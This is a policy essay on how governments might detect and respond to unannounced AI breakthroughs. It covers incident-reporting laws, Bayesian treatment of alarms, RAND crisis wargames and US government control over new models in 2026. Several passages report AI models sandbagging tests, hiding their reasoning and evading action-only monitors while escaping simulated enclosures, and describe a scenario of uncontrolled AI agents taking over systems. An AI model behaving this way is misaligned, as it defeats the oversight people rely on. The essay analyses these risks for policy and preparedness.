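The American government once had a trip wire based on computing power. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, a developer training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures and its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold was exact, and developers could tell before training whether a model would cross it. But it would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026, which took less computing. The executive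 order of June 2026, which succeeded Biden's, relies on voluntary access.

The European Union's lower computing threshold still applies. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code gives them two to 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's public summary under this code and the safety framework that California requires.

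California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

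New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will be stricter than California's law on timing. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and they must report even if they only reasonably believe that one has happened. California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025). Davis Polk says that reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services. Amendments that bring the act closer to California's law became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives January 1, 2027 as the act's effective date.

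Both states' incident rules are poorly suited to an unannounced breakthrough. California's definition of an incident includes losing control of a model, if that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that could break into almost any computer would not count as an incident as long as it stayed on the company's servers and did what its developers asked.

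Another California duty comes closer. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to the legislature's digest of *SB 53*. The summary could reveal a dangerous capability before anyone outside the company has suffered harm. But it goes to a state office rather than to the NSA, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The public will see much less, since the National Law Review describes the annual reports on incidents as anonymised summaries. The first is due on January 1, 2027.

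### How much an alarm proves

Suppose officials think a rival has a 2 percent chance of a hidden breakthrough in any quarter. Their indicator goes off in 80 percent of quarters with a breakthrough (its hit rate) and in 5 percent of quarters without one (its false alarm rate). These numbers are only for illustration.

If the alarm goes off, it is tempting to think that a breakthrough is about 80 percent likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a much lower answer:

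P(breakthrough | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.016 / 0.065 ≈ 0.25

Over 1,000 quarters, a breakthrough would happen in 20, and the alarm would go off in 16 of those. It would also go off in 49 of the other 980 quarters, so only 16 of the 65 alarms would be real. An alarm still gives officials a lot of information, since it raises the probability of a breakthrough from 2 percent to about 25 percent. But a breakthrough remains unlikely, because quarters without one are so much more common.

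Working in odds makes it easier to add further evidence. Before the alarm, the odds of a breakthrough were 2 to 98. An alarm is 16 times as likely when there is a breakthrough as when there is not (80 divided by 5), so it raises the odds to 32 to 98. A second independent alarm with the same error rates raises them to 512 to 98, a probability of about 84 percent.

This result requires the reports to be independent. If an intelligence report and a newspaper article about a breakthrough both trace back to the same engineer's remark at a conference, the article adds no evidence and the probability stays at 25 percent. Officials who do not know that the reports share a source could easily treat that probability as near certainty.

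Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). METR's figure for software engineering was about 4.2 months. The agreement makes both estimates more believable, but less so than agreement between unrelated methods would, because both groups compare models with human experts in much the same way.

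An indicator that does not go off is also evidence. If one alarm puts the probability of a breakthrough at 25 percent, and a second, equally good and independent indicator does not go off, the probability falls to about 6 percent. Officials who hear only about the alarms will therefore overestimate the danger.

Adding indicators improves the chance of catching a breakthrough but also produces more false alarms. If ten independent indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a quarter with no breakthrough, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 percent. If officials respond only when at least two indicators go off, the chance that they respond to a false alarm falls to about 9 percent.

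Governments could estimate an indicator's false alarm rate by running it for several years or by applying it to old data. The hit rate is much harder to estimate because there have been so few breakthroughs. A partial substitute would be to give testers a model whose abilities the organisers already know and see whether the testers find those abilities.

### Missed breakthroughs and false alarms

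Officials can usually catch more breakthroughs by lowering the threshold, but then they must deal with more false alarms. The following figures, again only for illustration, keep the 2 percent prior and compare three settings of one indicator:

| Setting | Breakthroughs missed | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | 25% |
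| Strict | 50% | 1% | 51% |

The best setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let C be the cost of responding to a false alarm and L the loss that a response would prevent if the alarm were real. Responding is worthwhile when the probability of a breakthrough is greater than C / (C + L). If L is 20 times C, officials should respond at anything above about 5 percent, so a single alarm from the middle setting is more than enough to justify a response. If L equals C, they should wait until the probability passes 50 percent.

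A single alarm can therefore justify some responses but not others. A 25 percent chance is plenty of reason to telephone the company, run more tests or speed up software repairs, but a very weak reason to sabotage another country's data centres, because a mistake would do enormous harm.

The American fallout detectors of 1949 were useful despite many false alarms, because an alarm led only to more flights and better chemical analysis, which could establish whether a nuclear test had taken place. AI has no follow-up check as decisive, which is a reason to be more careful about automatic responses.

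The wording of a rule often implicitly sets the balance between misses and false alarms. New York's "reasonably believe" wording will produce more reports than California's rule, including more mistaken ones. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" also accepts more false alarms in order to reduce misses. Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious.

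### Warning time and breakout time

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. Warning time has to be longer than the time officials need to assess the signal, decide what to do and do it. When a rival is moving towards a decisive capability in secret, the limit is its breakout time. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb. Any delay in detection uses up part of the breakout time, so a response can succeed only if:

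breakout time − detection delay > time to assess + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a rival's breakout takes 180 days, and inspectors who test its models every 90 days detect it up to 90 days after it starts. If officials then need 30 days to assess the evidence, 15 to decide and 30 to act, they have 15 days to spare in the worst case. If automated research halved the breakout time to 90 days, the delay in detection alone could use up all of it.

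Nobody has a reliable figure for breakout time in AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists as an open question how long it would take to reach a given capability level from different starting points. The answer is also likely to change quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months, but by February it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. For an ability three doublings away, the expected wait would have fallen from 24 months to about 14. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off.

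More frequent testing shortens the delay in detection, but it can make the tests worse. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six, because its teams had been running tests when they could have been improving them. It also dropped a numerical safety buffer between current models and each threshold, because the science of testing was not mature enough to support one. Google DeepMind keeps the idea of a buffer and may test more often if rapid progress makes the buffer too small.

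Carrying out a decision can take longer than making it. OpenAI made a decision about Astra within days of getting its test results. Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not finished moving them to more secure systems. OpenAI was one company working on its own computers, so a government that needed thousands of organisations to repair their software would probably take much longer.

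### Why trip wires fail

A test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its main cyber tests, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still solved nearly all of the longest tasks. Without the limit, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate the length of task they could handle. Once models solve nearly every task in a test, the results can't show whether a further gain is small or huge.

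AISI also uses harder exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network in many steps. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. These exercises leave more room to measure progress, though AISI warns that the results do not show how models would perform against well-defended company systems.

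Testers sometimes don't try hard enough to get a model's best performance. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has listed this among the problems it is studying.

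Other trip wires fail because it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research then in force, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Given that doubt, it sensibly published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it again.

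METR's later estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, which falls inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate could not settle the question even if METR and Anthropic measured progress in the same way, which they may not. Anthropic also has to judge whether automation was a large part of the cause. Vague thresholds matter outside the companies too, because lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on company frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes.

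A clear alarm can still fail if nobody has agreed how to respond. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had to work out many of the details after the Astra alarm, and by August 18 it had decided it needed a broader approach than the framework provided.

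Companies can also withdraw a response they have promised. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of every competitor. It argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may well be right, but after this change a government can no longer count on Anthropic to pause when an alarm is raised there.

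*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's new model speeds up its AI research tenfold. The company's tests show dangerous abilities, but it keeps using the model because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Some employees are worried but do not know whom to tell. The indicator works, but there is no duty to report and no agreed response. The paper recommends regular government interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, auditors inside the companies, and emergency plans with triggers that officials agree on in advance and practise in drills.

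The newest problem is that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. Companies often use one AI model to watch another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2, 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the abstract of the technical report behind these findings, adds that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

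These monitors look for misconduct rather than breakthroughs, but testers also use visible reasoning to notice when a model has recognised a test or is holding back. If testers can no longer see that reasoning, they will miss more. In the earlier example, suppose the hit rate fell from 80 to 40 percent while the false alarm rate stayed at 5 percent. The chance that an alarm was real would fall from 25 to 14 percent, and the chance that a breakthrough had occurred in a quarter without an alarm would roughly triple, from 0.4 to 1.3 percent. Faster responses would not make up for this, because the 30 minutes OpenAI's staff have to deal with an alarm begin only after a monitor has noticed something.

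## What officials choose in simulated AI crises

Officials who are warned in time about a major AI breakthrough still have to decide how to respond. In Washington, that decision would probably go through the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. Researchers have simulated the committee's secret meetings and recorded what people with government experience recommend.

RAND runs a series of these exercises, called Infinite Potential or "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's overview of the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now refers to hundreds of simulations.

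### How a "Day After" exercise works

The method predates concern about AI. RAND had used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare in 1995. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs of the exercise between January and June of that year, using an imagined conflict that set Iran against the United States and its allies over a threat to Saudi Arabia. The designers revised the exercise during the series.

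The AI version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each participant represents the interests of a department but does not have to imitate anyone who has run it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and participants assume the rest of the world looks much as it does today.

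In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. Participants ask questions, discuss what the events mean for national security, review options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president. The second turn is set later in the crisis, when the facts have changed, usually for the worse. At the end, the facilitator asks participants what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups also consider what the government could have done before the crisis began.

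Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts then compare notes from several runs to identify the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had and the plans they wanted to have ready.

In a report on one of the scenarios, Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) say they chose this approach because they expect American policy to develop mostly through crises rather than through laws passed beforehand. They reason that the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be very large, but nobody can say in much detail what they will be. Girven says explicitly that the goal is preparedness, not prediction, which is a reason for caution when citing these exercises as evidence of what a government would do.

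### When a rival is suddenly ahead

The scenario closest to an unannounced breakthrough is Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times. In it, China suddenly fields an AI system for cyber operations that outclasses American defences. Participants tended to prefer an aggressive response, acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it, and they faced a dilemma over how much to disclose.

Officials would want a copy of the model because American engineers could use it to find and repair the flaws that China could exploit. The engineers could also learn how good the system was, which intelligence reports are unlikely to settle. But China might mistake a break-in to copy the model for the start of an attack.

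Disruption has a different weakness, because the owner of a trained model can keep copies in several places. An attack on one data centre might delay Chinese operations, but Beijing would also learn from it that Washington knew about the system and feared it. Chinese leaders who expected further attacks might then decide to use the system while they still had the advantage. An American government would therefore need some confidence that it could disable the system for long enough to matter, but it would know least about a newly discovered program.

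Deciding whether to warn the likely targets is at least as hard. If the government warns banks, power companies and hospitals, they can start repairs and prepare to work without their computers. But the warning may expose the source of the intelligence, frighten the public and give Beijing a reason to act before the repairs are finished. Staying silent protects the source but leaves the targets open to attack. The NSA's encryption warning of December 2, 2026, which followed private reports from AI companies, raised a similar question of whom to tell.

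I don't think we should assume that officials would be as aggressive in a real alarm. In the script, the Chinese system's superiority is a given. A real committee might have only one suspicious indicator, which in the earlier worked example raised the chance of a breakthrough to just 25 percent. Officials who would disrupt a model they know to be dangerous might well hesitate if there were a 75 percent chance that it didn't exist. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want once they were convinced, and therefore of how much influence whoever convinces them would have on the response.

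Some American politicians assume that the United States has a small lead over China in AI. Defense One (2026) quoted Michael McCaul, a member of Congress, as saying in July 2026 that China was "three to five months behind us" on models like Anthropic's Mythos. Cyber Surprise removes that lead, so a committee that had been planning around it would have to revise its plans and respond to the crisis at the same time.

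A 2026 US Army exercise with industry showed another drawback of responding quickly. General Eubank, of the Army's cyber command, told reporters that the main lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. According to Breaking Defense (2026), a cyberattack may be so severe and fast that the military has to let agents make high-stakes decisions that only people now make. Eubank listed 19 things to work on, none of which was a product to buy.

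*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends bringing more AI experts into government, making critical infrastructure more resilient, using AI responsibly in cyber defence and running more wargames. These measures take time, but none requires officials to be sure that a rival has made a breakthrough, so the government could begin all of them before an alarm.

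Two Moonshots, another RAND scenario with six runs, deals with a breakthrough that has not yet happened. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

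According to Predd and colleagues, participants first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims, since China's timetable might be unrealistic and the American company had an interest in exaggerating. Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw a chance to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. New power plants would do little to help within China's 12-month timetable, but access to data might.

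Participants disagreed mainly about how much being first would matter. Some thought that the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. They wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, and they gave more weight to options that would help American developers even if they reduced stability between the United States and China. Participants who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

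Both camps had the same briefing, but they disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what AGI was. Someone who imagines a decisive weapon will think there is much less time to act than someone who imagines a very good office worker. More intelligence about China would not resolve that difference. A government could at least agree before a crisis on what a company would have to demonstrate for officials to treat its claim as a national emergency.

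### When nobody knows who attacked

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

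RAND ran this scenario four times from the spring of 2025. In every run, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants considered suitable |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
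| An AI agent outside human control | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

The United States could not easily do all of these at once. If it mobilised in the Taiwan Strait, China would be unlikely to help it lock down networks. If the real cause then came out a week later, the mistaken mobilisation would be hard to undo. Participants therefore wanted the government to invest in faster attribution (establishing who is responsible for an attack). They also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had caused harm by accident or on someone's orders.

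Smith and colleagues also report that participants considered some steps safe whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. A real committee could take most of these steps in the first hours. The government would still need to explain them carefully to other states, because suddenly securing military communications can look like preparation for an attack.

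Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards a more aggressive response and towards preventive steps, even disruptive ones. In a set of cyber-crisis wargames by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uncertainty tended to make participants more cautious. Those in the scenarios involving China and Russia held back from quick retaliation because they could not be sure who had attacked, according to CSIS's account as reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025).

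The two findings are compatible. Officials can find it harder to choose a target because they are unsure who attacked, and also find it harder to do nothing because they fear another attack. In a real crisis they would probably feel both pressures, and the outcome might depend on whether investigators could identify the attacker before the next attack.

Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted to disconnect the systems most at risk, but they did not know which those were or whether the government could arrange a shutdown on that scale. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own many of the machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad, so officials would have to negotiate with them during the emergency. Some participants suggested physical off switches, since an attacker who controlled a machine's software could make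 it ignore an electronic command. Participants in two of the exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights.

In the second turn, participants in all four runs wanted to strike back at the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to better understand the agents' goals, in case communication was possible.

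Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what civilians should do. Some participants favoured a form of civil defence in which people might destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

All four groups wanted international cooperation against the agents, including with China, and said that a private channel for this kind of emergency should exist beforehand. In the first turn, some of the same people had considered how to pre-empt Chinese military action. They still distrusted other states and wanted ways to deter them from exploiting the crisis.

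### Threats without a single enemy

In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

Participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only strengthens existing ones. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the top capability. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the exercises, containing the AI capabilities themselves looked infeasible, and participants consistently put resilience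 first, for example by expanding stocks of medical countermeasures.

These priorities are much more defensive than those in Cyber Surprise. Stealing or disabling one model does little good if many groups are close to having their own.

The European exercises had a similar problem. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran one exercise in each of three countries: Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer was backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks.

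Participants argued about whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine operational problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could not independently measure FlowGPT's dangers, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. Restricting the model would have meant acting against a company the state had funded and admitting that the state's oversight had failed.

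In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and let anyone download and run it. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks, so participants lost most of their remaining influence. They turned to protecting critical systems and considered whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with potential adversaries.

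They also reached a partial answer to the disclosure dilemma in Cyber Surprise. Giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk seemed more useful to them than staying silent or warning the whole public. A hospital can act on a message about which software to repair first, while a general announcement about dangerous AI mostly spreads alarm. Targeted messages can still leak, though, and the European script included no foreign government waiting to see how much its rivals knew.

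Canada took a looser approach. On March 26, 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They discussed five possible worlds in 2030 rather than playing out a crisis. The worlds differed in how capable AI had become, whether people could control it and how many developers were at the frontier.

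In one of these worlds, several actors have superintelligent systems they can control, and the main danger is a war fought at machine speed. In another, a single actor has such a system and could impose a global tyranny. An unannounced breakthrough could turn the first into the second, or make a rival believe that it had.

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, lists recommendations that participants raised, including arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in key military decisions and a ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Another recommendation is to consider "protocols for scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that one attack on an AI project does not lead to uncontrolled escalation. Participants in Cyber Surprise wanted to be able to disrupt a rival's model, whereas this proposal would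 set rules for disruption in advance. The report also urges countries outside the leading group to prepare agreements that the AI powers could join later, which is a natural role for Canada.

### What Americans and Europeans reached for first

In RAND's American exercises about China, participants first asked how far ahead China was and how the United States could stop it, catch up with it or come to terms with it. The European officials focused more on their own institutions, including what should count as a crisis, their ability to test models and their relationship with a national company.

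The different scripts are a simpler explanation for this than national temperament or the United States' greater power to act. RAND gave the Americans a Chinese program and gave the Europeans criminals using a domestic product. When the American script had no single rival to defeat, as in Viral Uplift, participants also turned to early warning and resilience. In Robot Insurgency, a change in the facts moved the same group from confronting China to wanting its help.

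A fair comparison would give Cyber Surprise to European officials and FlowGPT, the European script, to American ones. Testing American officials on FlowGPT would be especially useful because it looks more like the problem their government faced in June 2026 than Cyber Surprise does. The government then had to act against a leading domestic developer, and made Anthropic withdraw two models.

Both the American and European groups wanted governments to be able to judge technical claims for themselves, and to have plans and international channels in place before a crisis. These shared views deserve more weight than the groups' differences because they emerged under quite different scripts, although such measures are fairly easy to agree to in a game where nobody has to pay for them.

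### How far play predicts behaviour

Viral Uplift had 119 participants, but they sat in ten groups, and people in the same room influence one another, so for many purposes there are ten observations. If a share *p* of all similar groups would make a given choice, the chance of seeing that choice in all of *n* runs is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With six runs, this chance is above 5 percent as long as *p* is above about 61 percent, so complete agreement would be compatible with nearly four in ten such groups choosing something else. The threshold is 47 percent with four runs and 74 percent with ten.

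These calculations also assume that the groups are a random sample, which they are not. RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or national security, and found others through recommendations. Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, seven were current or former principals, ten were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had no principals, and nine of its 12 members were junior analysts. A real Principals Committee would know much more about its own powers, and probably less about AI, than these groups did.

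The design of an exercise can also influence what participants choose. RAND designed Robot Insurgency to concentrate on loss of control, so it is unsurprising that participants asked for ways to fight AI agents. The fictional staffs also supply the courses of action, and a group is more likely to discuss an option it has been given. RAND changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes the runs harder to compare.

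Participants in a simulation face no real consequences if they recommend an attack on a Chinese data centre and turn out to be wrong. That might make them bolder than they would be in office, though some may be more careful because colleagues are watching and someone is taking notes. A two-hour exercise also leaves out the exhaustion and the arguments between departments that build up over a week of real crisis.

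The lack of a live opponent is probably the most serious gap for a study of escalation. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so a group that chooses an aggressive response never faces a Chinese reply to it. The exercises can show that officials find disruption attractive, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would work.

CSIS tried to fill this gap in July 2026 with an AI agent. *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of both parties from two House committees played Washington during a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. The agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, five in traditional transport and five in areas such as stolen credentials and logistics software. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens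 there than its opponent.

The agent first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, it kept attacking ports but also targeted the commercial software that connects shippers with their customers. In the third move, it shifted to corrupting the information planners use to schedule cargo. The members of Congress could see how each defensive choice exposed something else, which a fixed script cannot show in the same way.

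But an AI opponent has its own limitations. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe evaluated an AI-played Russia in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic. She found it promising as an analytic tool but poor at modelling the psychology of leaders, strategic culture and friction between institutions. It also missed the volatile, personal decisions that she considers characteristic of Russia in a crisis. These factors could turn a misread AI breakthrough into an attack, so a calm and rational simulated Beijing might make an aggressive American response look safer than it is.

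Other researchers have turned wargames into experiments, with enough players to compare results statistically. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes two such games. Signal produced data on how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, and Tantalus examines deterrence in cyberspace alongside nuclear and conventional forces. If players behave differently when researchers change one feature of a game, that is some evidence that the feature matters. Researchers still have to assume that a president would respond to it roughly as the players did, and there are too few real crises of this kind to check.

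RAND could do some of this. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes such as a working system for rapid attribution, to see whether they help participants respond. RAND could similarly change Cyber Surprise by telling some groups that the Chinese system certainly exists and others that there is a 25 percent chance it does. If both kinds of group wanted to disrupt the Chinese system, that would be much more worrying than anything the exercises have found so far.

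## How the US government took hold of new models in 2026

In April 2026, American officials faced a jump in AI hacking ability that came from an American company rather than from China. Over the next eight months, they used a presidential order, an export control letter, an informal request and secret vetting to gain a say over which models companies could release and to whom, although Congress passed no law giving them that power.

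| Step | Power or request | Who decided | How long it took or lasted | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview stays private, April 7 | None | Anthropic | About two months, until Fable 5 came out | Anthropic's announcement |
| Executive order, June 2 | Presidential order for a voluntary scheme | President Trump | 60 days to design the scheme | The order, but not the finished scheme |
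| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Export controls | Commerce Department | 19 days for Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement, but not the government's letter |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | Request to OpenAI | White House | 12 days | OpenAI's announcement |
| Vetting of unreleased models | Not known | NSA and other officials | Not known | Nothing official until Axios reported it in December |

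### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview, and the government was poorly placed to check the company's claims about the model. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, got a new director in April, but officials fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

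Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, described what the NSA had told him about Mythos and classified systems. ITnews, a Ukrainian technology site, reported that the model had broken into almost all of the NSA's secret systems within hours during a controlled security test.

If that is right, it is stronger evidence of danger than any result on a simulated network. But its strength depends heavily on how much access the testers gave the model at the start. Classified networks rely heavily on their separation from the internet for security, so a model that starts inside one has a far easier job than a foreign hacker who first has to get in.

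Other experts thought officials were overstating the threat. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that in June more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that nothing made Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, uniquely dangerous. This does not really contradict the story about the NSA, because the letter was about a public model whose safeguards someone had partly bypassed, and the NSA would presumably have tested a model with few safeguards or none.

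### The June order

The White House invited leading AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI in late May but abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed a nearly identical text on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. An earlier proposal would have given the government 90 days with each new model, but the final version allowed up to 30, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The law firm adds that the public may wait longer than 30 days, because a wider release usually follows the one to trusted partners.

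Much of the White House order is about securing computer systems rather than controlling models. It gave the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Because attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired, these measures make sense even if Mythos was less capable than Anthropic said.

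The choice of the Treasury surprised some specialists. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* links the choice to concern for the financial sector and to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had been discussing the threat with industry and AI developers for months. But CSIS notes that offices with much more cyber expertise had only consulting roles. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order could make government systems a more attractive target if the government uses them to store sensitive details of models and software flaws.

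Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the scheme for access to new models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 53 days before the deadline. It was the first public model of the kind that had prompted the order, and the government did not yet have an agreed way to review it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company switched off both models for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check users'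 nationality in real time.

The letter came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The government did not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such "is-informed" letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China, but it had never before used this power against every foreign national. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says the letter reportedly also invoked controls on exports for military intelligence.

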